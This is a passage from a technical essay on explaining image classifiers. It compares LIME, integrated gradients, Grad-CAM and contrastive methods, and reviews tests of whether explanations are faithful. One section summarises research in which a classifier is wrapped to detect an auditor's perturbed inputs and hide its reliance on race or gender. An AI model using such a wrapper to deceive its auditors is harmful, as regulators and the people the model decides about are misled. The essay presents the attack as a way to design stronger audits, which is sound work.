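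They blame the copies' weights, which their formula multiplies by about 10^−7 for each hidden region. A copy with half of its 20 regions hidden therefore has a weight of about 10^−70. With weights this small, the penalty dominates the fit and pushes every score towards zero. This diagnosis depends on their measure of distance. Under the measure that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default, a copy with half its regions hidden has a weight of about 0.5, so vanishing weights can't be the general explanation.

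The number of regions seems to be a more widespread cause. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) points out that if LIME hides each region with probability one half, nearly every copy has about half its regions hidden. With 50 regions, the chance that a copy keeps at least 45 is about two in a billion. The explanation is supposed to describe the classifier near the original picture, but the samples are nearly all far from it. In one example, a network classified a photograph as a hyena with 99.5% confidence. With 50 regions, LIME's scores highlighted parts of the picture, but they became steadily more jumbled as the number rose to 200, because the half-hidden copies all received similar outputs. Rashid and colleagues propose drawing the number of visible regions uniformly from the whole range, which is close to the sampling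 that the original LIME paper describes.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the choice of regions affects LIME's stability, on a network that sorts scanned documents into types. They ran LIME repeatedly and compared its rankings of the regions, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings. The correlation was 0.43 for the default superpixels, 0.79 for another common kind, 0.93 for boxes around blocks of text, and 0.975 for a plain four-by-four grid. They used no penalty, so a penalty can't explain the low correlations. Finer divisions generally gave less stable rankings, as expected when a similar number of samples has to determine more coefficients.

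A small judge can be run on all 65,536 combinations of cells in a four-by-four grid, so no sampling is needed and the resulting Shapley values or linear coefficients don't change from run to run. But a stable explanation can still miss an important detail. Many of the scanned documents carried identification codes that gave away their type. In 15 of the 60 documents Telnoff and colleagues checked, the code ranked as the most important region when the regions were text boxes. With superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Each code was small, and the superpixels merged it with the background. Similarly, each cell of a four-by-four grid covers 49 pixels of a 28 by 28 picture, so its score can't show whether the judge responded to a stroke or to a few faint dots beside it.

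### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Scoring each of the 7,840 pixels of evidence by removing them in combinations is impractical, but a single backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. However, a plain gradient can miss a pixel's contribution when the output saturates. Suppose the judge's output is twice the brightness of one pixel up to a brightness of 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the whole output depends on that pixel.

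Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_p = (x_p − x′_p) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_p dα

In the saturated example with a black baseline, the gradient is 2 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the pixel gets a score of 1. If f is differentiable everywhere, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. In practice, a finite sum replaces the integral. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a range of 20 to 300 steps for an approximation within 5%, and each step requires computing one gradient. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) is an easy way to check whether there were enough steps.

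The case for the method rests on a list of axioms, one of which is that if two inputs differ in a single feature and get different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. The original argument was that only integrated gradients satisfied certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to that claim, and proves that each of four other sets of axioms singles out the method within a class of methods. These results support the method for someone who already accepts the axioms, but they don't make up for what the scores leave out, such as interactions between features, which the 2017 paper says it doesn't address.

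The method can explain either the judge or the whole system. For the judge, the path goes from ten blank slots to the actual evidence, and each step is αE, the actual evidence uniformly dimmed. For the whole system, the path goes from a black picture to the actual one, and the advocates compute new maps at each step. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends integrated gradients to the layers inside a network, so the method can also follow the evidence as the picture brightens. Both paths start with blank evidence and end with the evidence for x, so they explain the same total change, but they can divide it differently among the advocates. Following the evidence as the picture brightens also separates the effect of content from that of the maps, even when the total change is large, because each small step changes the evidence by a_{i,p} · Δx_p + x_p · Δa_{i,p}.

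Integrated gradients and LIME agree well only on simple networks. Garreau and Mardaoui summed integrated gradients within each superpixel and compared the top five regions with LIME's. The average overlap, measured as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. It was 0.35 for Inception v3 on larger photographs, where chance would give about 0.05. LIME's instability may account for some of this disagreement, but for a deep judge, the two methods would probably highlight some different regions.

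Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the cheapest of these methods apart from the plain gradient, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass. It explains a convolutional network through a late layer, which contains a set of grids A_m, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position u. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight β_m, then combines the grids:

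M(u) = max(0, Σ_m β_m · A_m(u))

The resulting heat map is coarse because late layers usually have low resolution. If the judge has reduced a 28 by 28 picture to a 7 by 7 grid, each cell stands for a block of 16 pixels. Taking the maximum with zero also discards anything that counted against the class. In an Advocacy Net, an ordinary convolutional judge combines the ten slots in its first layer, so Grad-CAM can show which parts of the picture supported the class but not which advocate supplied that support.

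### What replaces a removed piece

Every method that removes part of the input must replace it with something, and integrated gradients needs a baseline for the same reason. A black or grey patch in an ordinary photograph is an unfamiliar object that can itself affect the output. The 2019 paper on generative models tries to avoid this by filling the gap with a synthetic but realistic continuation of the image.

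Zeroed inputs should disrupt an Advocacy Net's judge less than they disrupt an ordinary classifier, since the judge was trained on dimmed and partly erased pixels. Attention maps could in principle produce even the dimmed evidence along the path of integrated gradients. The encoder, however, was trained on complete pictures, so blanking part of the picture to explain the whole system may still disrupt the advocates.

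An explainer's masks also differ from an advocate's maps. The explainer removes a straight-edged grid cell from all ten slots at once, whereas the advocates' maps have graded weights and erase different pixels in different slots. Researchers have built classifiers that fool LIME and SHAP by exploiting how artificial such inputs look. A blank slot may not be neutral either. If the judge has learned that a dark trouser slot means the picture doesn't show trousers, blanking that slot counts as evidence against trousers. Blanking all ten slots tests for this. If the classes are equally common, the judge should give each about 0.1, and a much higher value for one class shows that it doesn't treat blank slots as uninformative.

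Another option is to fill a slot with the same advocate's evidence for other, randomly chosen pictures and average the results. This evidence looks realistic, but the score then measures the effect of evidence unrelated to this picture, rather than the effect of a blank slot, where the advocate passes nothing on. Borrowed evidence may also contradict the other nine slots in ways the judge has never encountered.

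The baseline also determines whether an attribution can show a missing stroke. With a black baseline, the pixels in the gap at the top of a 4 don't change, so they always score zero. LIME has the same problem by default, because it fills each region with its average colour, and the average of a black region is black. With a white baseline, or the average evidence from many pictures, those pixels do change and can get a nonzero score. An attribution can then identify the gap as a reason for "4", which no argument map can do.

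### Why 9 and not 4

People often want to know why the verdict was one class rather than another. Fox and Wiens found that the competing Advocacy Net confused some pairs of classes, including 4 and 9, less often than the Multi-Attention Net did, but an explanation of "9" alone wouldn't show what separated the two digits. In a network with ten classes, the stem of a 9 may raise the probability of "9" by ruling out 0. Its positive score is then justified, even though the stem may support "4" just as much.

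The simplest remedy is to explain a different number, the logarithm of the odds between the two classes:

log(ŷ[9] / ŷ[4]) = s_9 − s_4

The scores s are the judge's outputs before the softmax converts them to probabilities, so the difference between two classes' scores doesn't depend on the other eight classes' scores. If the stem adds 2 to both scores, it contributes nothing to the difference. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients need no new calculation, because the attribution for the difference is the difference between the two scores' attributions. The same is true of LIME, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the penalty. Grad-CAM has to run again on the difference because it discards the negative values when it computes each class's map.

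Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, start from research on how people explain things to each other, much of which holds that people explain by contrast. Their method uses the weight of evidence, a quantity from information theory. For evidence e and two hypotheses h and h′, it is

woe = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

Suppose a closed loop appears in 90% of the pictures a judge calls "9" and 5% of those it calls "4". The loop's weight in favour of 9 is then log 18, or about 2.9. A stem that appears in 95% of both has a weight of zero. The total weight plus the logarithm of the prior odds, which describe how common the classes are, equals the logarithm of the final odds. Unlike most methods, this separates the picture's contribution from that of the prior odds.

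When there are many classes, the method eliminates them in stages. It might first explain why a patient's symptoms suggest a viral disease rather than a bacterial one, and then why they suggest flu rather than other viral diseases. If each stage removes about half of the remaining classes, ten classes take three or four stages.

Estimating the probabilities P(e | h) is the hard part. Most classifiers don't calculate them, so the method fits a separate model to the inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. It does this only once, whereas LIME needs a new fit for every prediction, but Alvarez-Melis and colleagues say that the method's use on images is currently limited. An Advocacy Net would be especially difficult because its ten slots hold dimmed copies of the same picture. A common shortcut treats the pieces of evidence as independent within each class, so it could count the same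 stroke ten times.

The weight of evidence also doesn't measure what the judge used. Suppose the judge uses only the top stroke, and 9s with that stroke also tend to have a curved tail. The tail is then more common among the pictures the judge classifies as "9", so it gets a positive weight if the method considers it first or treats the pieces as independent. If the method considers the tail after the stroke and conditions on the stroke, the tail's weight is zero. LIME and Shapley values would give the tail a score of zero in either case, because removing it never changes the output.

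In the paper's user study, ten machine-learning practitioners used the method to explain a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior class probabilities, even though a tutorial of about 40 minutes had covered them. Seven used the explanations in stages and accurately answered questions about why the classifier had ruled out particular categories. Two answered incorrectly because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value. Participants also liked switching between scores for single features and scores for groups. The study had no comparison method, and it used named features of news articles, such as length and sentiment, which are much easier to discuss than the pixels in a judge's evidence.

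## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Different attribution methods produced different scores for the judge of the handwritten 9, and someone who sees only a heat map can't tell which scores to believe. Nobody has the true explanation of a deep judge to compare them with, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. The tester changes something, works out how the change should affect a faithful explanation, and checks whether it had that effect on the explanation being tested.

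The tester first has to decide whether the explanation is about the judge alone or the whole system. An attribution for the judge is tested by changing the evidence while keeping the argument maps fixed, and one for the whole system by changing the picture and letting the advocates compute new maps. Using the wrong test can make a correct explanation fail, because changing a region that the judge never received can still change the verdict through the maps.

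### Randomising weights and labels

The easiest test is to break the network on purpose and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two ways to do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where a saliency map is an attribution displayed as a picture. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the explanation after each layer. The other shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network only guesses on new pictures, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

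The tests covered Inception v3 and small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Randomizing the weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, as it should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for "bird", so a person inspecting the maps would probably not notice the problem.

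Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and much of the ranking of scores by size remained. But the signed scores lost nearly all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues say the bird stayed visible because the method multiplies by the picture. Random numbers multiplied by a picture still look like the picture, especially if the background is black.

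An Advocacy Net also computes its evidence by multiplying the picture by an argument map, pixel by pixel. Suppose half of a picture's pixels are black and the rest fully bright, and two maps contain unrelated random weights between 0 and 1. The evidence from the two maps will have a correlation of 0.6, entirely because both were multiplied by the same picture. The tester should therefore compare the argument maps themselves, and only over lit pixels.

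Randomising the judge's weights cannot change an argument map, because the advocates compute the maps before the judge runs. An argument map therefore only has to change when the advocates' weights change, whereas an attribution for the judge has to change when the judge's weights do.

Passing the randomisation test proves little about whether an explanation is faithful, because a method that used the model's weights to seed a random-number generator would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a classifier that produces its own maps and is the closest case to argument maps. It reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation and concludes that they show what the model really sees, but the result doesn't support that conclusion.

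There is also no natural cutoff for failing the randomisation test. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, tested integrated gradients on three networks and got correlations of 0.512, 0.263 and −0.164 between the maps before and after randomising the weights. They call the first a marginal failure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how one randomises the weights. A sensible reference point is the correlation between the intact network's explanations of two unrelated pictures.

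### Deletion and insertion curves

If an explanation ranks a region first, removing that region should hurt the prediction most. A deletion test removes regions in ranked order and records the probability of the predicted class, c, after each removal. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, write the score as the area under the resulting curve:

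deletion score = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top-ranked fraction f) df

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds regions in the same order, so a high score is good in that test.

With all three regions visible, the judge of the handwritten 9 gives "9" a probability of 0.90. Removing only the top stroke lowers this to 0.50, removing only the left stroke lowers it to 0.60, and removing the stem never changes it. Removing the top stroke first therefore produces the sequence 0.90, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50. The area under the straight lines joining these points is (0.70 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3, or 0.567. The last column of the table uses a different way of removing regions, explained below.

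| Ranking in the explanation | Deletion, black fill | Insertion | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left, stem | 0.567 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| Top, stem, left | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.767 |
| Left, top, stem | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Stem, top, left | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.700 |

The first two rankings tie on deletion, although one of them puts the useless stem above the left stroke. Once the top stroke is removed, further removals don't affect this judge, so the deletion curve doesn't depend on the rest of the ranking. Insertion separates the two rankings, which is a good reason to report both scores. Both test only the order, so a method could exaggerate every contribution tenfold and get the same result.

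The last row gives the expected score of a random ranking. Compared with that, the 0.600 for "left first" looks much less impressive, and an explanation that starts with the stem and then the top stroke scores worse than a random ranking would on average. With only three regions, one random ranking in three matches the best deletion score, so a single picture is weak evidence.

If the tester blurs regions instead of blacking them out, a blurred top stroke still roughly closes the loop of the 9, so the judge gives 0.80. Blurring the left stroke gives 0.60, the same as blacking it out, and blurring both gives 0.50. Ranking the left stroke first now beats ranking the top stroke first, with a lower score of 0.600 against 0.667, although the judge and the explanations haven't changed.

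### The choice of filling in practice

The wafer audit by Jia and colleagues is a real case of such a reversal. They trained two convolutional networks and two transformers to sort maps of semiconductor wafers by defect pattern. Of the transformers, ViT-Tiny is an ordinary vision transformer, while Swin-Tiny keeps its features in a spatial grid, as the convolutional networks do. They explained each network with a method suited to its design and, as a control, with RISE, which runs a network on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network gave the class being explained.

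| Network and method | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blur | RISE, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

The first column averages three training runs, and the others come from one. Attention rollout appears more than twice as faithful as the other methods with zero filling, but it ranks third when the filling changes. Jia and colleagues defend zero as the natural filling because zero on a wafer map means no chip at that position. This is reasonable for wafers, but it limits the 0.211 result to zero-filled wafer maps.

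Even with the filling settled, the first column doesn't compare explanation methods cleanly, because each row changes the network as well as the method. The resolution changes too. Swin-Tiny's last layer is only a 2 by 2 grid on these pictures, so Grad-CAM must rank 4,096 pixels using only four values. The score also depends on the network's initial confidence. If every probability in the three-region example were a third lower, the best deletion score would drop from 0.567 to 0.378 with no change in the explanation. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four networks and may also have been the least confident.

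RISE nearly closes the gap, which suggests that most of it came from the methods rather than the networks. But RISE has an advantage in this test because it builds its maps by zeroing pixels, which is also how the test scores them. On photographs of industrial products, with networks pretrained on ImageNet, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks with a spatial grid. Attention rollout had the worst deletion score of the four native pairings on these photographs (0.770), but its maps overlapped most with the actual defects, so a map can locate a defect correctly without showing what the network used.

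A fairer comparison keeps the network fixed and varies only the explanation method. If the networks must differ, the tester can at least subtract the score of random rankings on each network from the method's score there.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, study what should fill the gap when a tester removes part of an input. Zeros can create patches unlike anything in the training data, and filling a gap from its neighbours can restore part of what the tester meant to remove. AIM instead takes replacement pixels from an adversarial copy of the picture, altered slightly to raise the network's loss. They compared the three fillings on images, sound and brain recordings, split into six kinds of feature. In all six, the explanation method that ranked as most faithful under AIM was different from the one that ranked first under either older filling. The two older fillings gave different top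 methods in two of the six.

Their check on the filling is more useful than the ranking. Under a random attribution, removing the "most important" features first should do as much damage on average as removing the "least important" first, so any consistent difference comes from the test. AIM generally came closer to zero on this check than the other fillings, though on images it produced the most consistent rankings in only five of nine settings, against four for filling from neighbours. AIM also measures something slightly different from deletion, which is how much damage a small adversarial change to these pixels can do. For an Advocacy Net, the adversarial copy would need a further restriction, because it may brighten pixels, which no argument map can do.

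### Beating a random choice

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the random baseline into the score. They work with text, keeping the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much of the prediction survives:

retained share = (s(kept words) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

In one example, a model calls a film review positive with a score of 0.78. The words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72 and an empty text scores 0.50, so the two words retain 79% of the full review's increase over the empty text. The test repeats this calculation for 50 random pairs of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

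They repeat this with two interventions, one that deletes the other words and one that replaces them with text from other examples. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in a Llama 3.2 model won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For a Qwen 2.5 model, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, though, the Llama model's win rate was higher under replacement (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%). They advise reporting both results and trusting them when they agree, which seems right, though the two interventions could share a bias.

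In 18 of 56 English configurations under deletion, the explanation did worse than random words. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, but that is too strong for most of them, since only two of the 18 win rates were below 40%. Even so, an explanation that only matches random words is worthless, and its raw score could have looked respectable without a baseline. They also found no correlation (within ±0.04) between win rates and overlap with the words people had marked as reasons. This result directly measures the gap between faithfulness and plausibility, though only for three models on one task.

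### Retraining after removal

A drop in probability after deletion may only mean that the network handles black patches poorly. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to avoid this problem. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test picture with a constant, then trains and tests a new network on the altered pictures. If the removed pixels were informative, accuracy should fall further than after removing the same number of pixels at random.

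ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the explanation was about. Suppose a judge recognizes a 9 only by its top stroke, though the curved tail would have worked equally well. A faithful explanation highlights the top stroke, but when ROAR removes that stroke, the new judge learns to use the tail. Accuracy barely drops, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Advocacy Nets are extremely redundant because up to ten slots hold dimmed copies of each pixel. The tester would have to remove a region from every slot. The new judge can also learn from the shape of the removed area, which is the weakness that lets encoding go undetected. ROAR is best read as measuring how much information about the class the removed pixels held across a dataset.

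Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, try a compromise, which is to train the original network on masked pictures as well as whole ones. Their concern is that deletion and insertion rank explanation methods differently from one picture to the next. They treat each picture as a rater of 12 methods and measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

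α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They report that training on masked or adversarial pictures can improve agreement significantly, depending on the dataset and the metric. An Advocacy Net's judge already gets some of this training from its advocates' masks.

### Planting a feature with known importance

In all of these tests, the tester doesn't know which features the judge relies on. Planting a feature in the training data creates a case where the tester can know this. For example, the tester could add a small bright square to the corner of most trouser pictures in the training set and train the system as usual. Adding the square to pictures of shirts should then change the verdict to trousers. If it does, the judge relies on the square, and a faithful attribution for those verdicts must rank the square first.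 In an Advocacy Net, the tester can also add the square to one slot at a time to find out which slot the judge reads it from, then check that the attribution identifies that slot.

The step with the shirts is essential because a judge that can already recognise trousers may ignore the square, and then an explanation that omits the square is correct.

If an explanation method misses a planted feature, that is strong evidence against the method, at least for features of that kind. The identification codes on scanned documents were in effect features planted by accident, and LIME with superpixels missed most of them. Finding a planted feature is weaker evidence in a method's favor, because a bright isolated square is about the easiest feature to find. Tests of a deep judge should also plant the kinds of features people worry about, such as a faint scatter of dots. They should include a pair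 of marks that affects the output only when exactly one of them is present, since a method that scores each mark separately can miss such a pair.

### Classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, ran what amounts to a planted-feature test with an opponent. They imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier f and has to let a regulator probe it. Since the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on look artificial, the company wraps f in a second classifier that can recognise them:

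e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here ψ is a harmless classifier that uses an irrelevant feature. A random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, was trained to tell real records from altered ones.

Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The classifier f decided by race alone for the defendants and communities, and by gender alone for the loan applicants. The wrapped classifier behaved like f on real records, so it also decided those by race or gender alone. They report that the explanations from standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test record.

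A deletion test would probably have missed it too. Blanking out race also creates an artificial record, which the harmless classifier handles, so the test would have confirmed the false explanation. Changing only the race in a real record would have a much better chance of catching it, because the changed record still looks real.

This attack is evidence that a judge's behaviour on artificial inputs needn't resemble its behaviour on real ones. It isn't evidence that an Advocacy Net's explanations are false, because nobody trains the net's judge to deceive an explainer. The tester can borrow the attack's method by training a classifier to tell masked evidence from ordinary evidence. If the classifier does this easily, explanations that rest on masked evidence need support from a more natural intervention, such as filling a slot with the same advocate's evidence for another picture.

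### Stability when the verdict stays the same

If a slight change to an image leaves the prediction the same but rearranges the explanation, a reader should hesitate to rely on the explanation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) test for this in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS). They rotate, shift, brighten, compress or add noise to a photograph, and compare the explanations only if the predicted class stays the same, because an explanation should change when the prediction does.

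Each score averages three measures of similarity, which are visual similarity, agreement in ranking, and overlap among the 100 highest values. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.722, integrated gradients 0.457, a gradient-based version of SHAP 0.429 and LIME 0.332. Unrelated rankings get 0.5 on the ranking measure, so the 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21. Much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its coarse 7 by 7 grid, which can't change much.

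I would use the principle from FASS but not its numbers. Its two tables of survival rates, meaning the share of pictures that kept their class after a change, are inconsistent. For ImageNet the average is 63.3%, but averaging the highest rate reported for each of the five changes gives only 40.8%. The networks had no additional training on the other two datasets, so their predictions there mean little. FASS also doesn't seem to rotate an explanation back before comparing it, in which case an explanation that correctly follows a rotated dog loses points.

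For an Advocacy Net, keeping the same class is too weak a condition, since the judge's confidence can drop from 0.95 to 0.40 without changing the class. The maps may also change with the picture, so the judge may have reached the same verdict from different evidence. The tester should check the judge's probabilities and the evidence before concluding that the explanation is at fault. Stability also doesn't make an explanation faithful, since a method that always highlights the top left corner is perfectly stable.

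### When methods and metrics disagree

Krishna and colleagues named the most common practical difficulty, conflicting explanations, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. The researchers formally define disagreement between explanations, examine how practitioners resolve it, and call for principled metrics to identify the reliable explanation.

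Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. For the judge that accepts exactly one lit cell, the Shapley values are zero when both cells are lit, but occlusion gives each cell −1 because removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Both results are correct by their own definitions, but they will seem contradictory to a person who treats both as "importance".

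*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. That may reduce confusion and favour simpler networks for which more methods work. But once training rewards agreement, agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

The metrics disagree as well. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues scored 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, covering 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and data. For images, the faithfulness metrics agreed about a method's rank better than random rankings would in only 44% of cases on average. The share was 100% for Expected Gradients, 56% for LIME and Grad-CAM, 33% for integrated gradients and zero for occlusion. The verdict on some of these methods can therefore depend heavily on which one or two metrics someone picks.

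Results for one network don't transfer to another, either. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, ranked 11 methods by six metrics on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, came first for ResNet-50 and last for a vision transformer. Grad-CAM came first for the transformer, and occlusion came first for CLIP, which has nearly the same design as the transformer but learned by matching pictures with captions.

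SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 in this benchmark, but its average rank across the six imaging domains was about 4.7, not much better than the 6 expected from random ranking. Kowsar and colleagues also found that faithfulness and stability often didn't go together, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other. They tested only correctly classified images, although people most want explanations for wrong verdicts. The chest X-ray audit did include errors. For one kind of wrong prediction, its maps tended to highlight real abnormalities more than chance would produce, and a doctor could easily have taken them as confirmation.

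No published ranking, then, can tell the owner of an Advocacy Net which method to use.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

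We can't tell from a pixel's attribution score alone whether brightening the pixel would raise the judge's output, even if the attribution method is complete. Suppose the output depends on only one pixel, and is 0.2 when that pixel is black (the baseline) and 0.9 at its current brightness of 0.8. Any complete method has to give the pixel a score of 0.7, the difference between the two outputs, whether the output is still rising at 0.8 or peaked earlier and is now falling.

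The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. The features must vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Take any two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". For every test that uses only the attribution,

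specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it's true, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss achieves equality. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input and bends the model further away until the attribution takes whatever value one likes.

Without further knowledge of the model, a SHAP or integrated-gradients score at one input guarantees nothing about how the output responds to a small change in the feature. A positive score doesn't imply that more of the feature raises the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the feature can be ignored. The theorem doesn't show that the scores are miscalculated or that every explanation fails.

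The theorem is also a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the sign of the score is still wrong for between 25% and 50% of models in a family of very simple polynomials, to which the theorem doesn't apply. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, though, and sampled ten per test. A single pixel rarely matters much, so the methods may do better on strokes and larger regions than these results suggest.

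*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising for complicated models, and proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It scores groups of features instead. In the handwritten 9, the two strokes as a group account for the whole rise of 0.40, and the stem accounts for none of it. Separate scores for the two strokes could not describe this as exactly.

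In the other reply, Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend fixing a narrow question and then querying the model directly. The gradient gives the correct answer for a very small change, and for larger changes one can try several values. Suppose the output can't change faster than the pixel does, and we want to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such a pixel more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. They report that ten pixels changing together would need about 20,000 trials, so this is practical only for testing specific suspicions.

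An Advocacy Net lends itself to narrow questions:

| Question about one verdict | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Would a very small change in this evidence pixel raise the output? | The judge's gradient |
| Would the verdict survive without the trouser evidence? | One run of the judge with that slot blank |
| How do the ten advocates share the change from ten blank slots? | Exact Shapley values from 1,024 runs |
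| Would dimming the sleeves by up to half change the verdict? | A few dozen runs at different brightness levels |

The theorem doesn't reach the second and third questions, because a slot that is either filled or blank has only two states.

### A minimum test set for an Advocacy Net

I think five tests are the minimum anyone should run before showing people an explanation of a judge's verdicts. The tests for encoding are also needed, because an attribution can be faithful to a judge that gets the answer from the shape of the maps.

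1. Randomise the judge's weights and recompute the attribution. Reject the method if the new attribution resembles the old one more closely than attributions for unrelated pictures resemble each other.
2. Run deletion and insertion on the evidence with the maps held fixed, once with blank filling and once with the same advocates' evidence for other pictures. Compare the explanation with 99 random choices of regions that match it in number, size and shape. Reject the explanation if it fails to beat at least 95 of them under both fillings.
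3. Plant a bright mark, a faint pattern and a pair of interacting marks in retrained copies of the system. Reject the method for any kind of feature that it misses after the judge has demonstrably used it.
4. Repeat the explanation with new random seeds, and with small changes to the picture that leave both the evidence and the judge's probabilities nearly the same. Reject any detail that doesn't recur.
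5. Turn the explanation into a prediction and try it. If the trouser evidence supposedly counted against trousers, blanking that slot should raise the probability of trousers.

ROAR is not on the list, because it tests a new judge. Requiring 95 out of 99 in the second test gives a 5% chance of passing by luck under one filling, so someone who explains a thousand verdicts should expect some worthless explanations to pass, and should also report how often the method wins across all of them. Failing the first test disqualifies a method for every picture, while failing the second disqualifies only the explanation of that one verdict, however sensible it looks, because regions chosen at random could have done as well.

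## Explaining the judge through concepts and explicit arguments

An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness and still be of little use to a reader. If a judge recognises shirts by scattered specks on the collar, a correct attribution highlights those specks, but the reader can't tell what they have in common with the specks on the next shirt. The alternative is to explain verdicts in units larger than pixels. The least invasive method looks for concepts inside the judge without changing it. A more invasive method trains extra networks to debate the judge's internal features, and the most invasive replaces the judge with a graph of training examples that count for and against each class.

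### Concepts that people already have

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known test for concepts, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in 2018. Suppose we want to know whether a judge uses sleeves. We collect pictures with and without sleeves, run both sets through the advocates, and record h, the list of numbers that one of the judge's inner layers produces for each picture. We then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction v in which its score rises fastest stands for "sleeves", and the judge's sensitivity to sleeves is

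S_c(E) = v · ∂s_c/∂h

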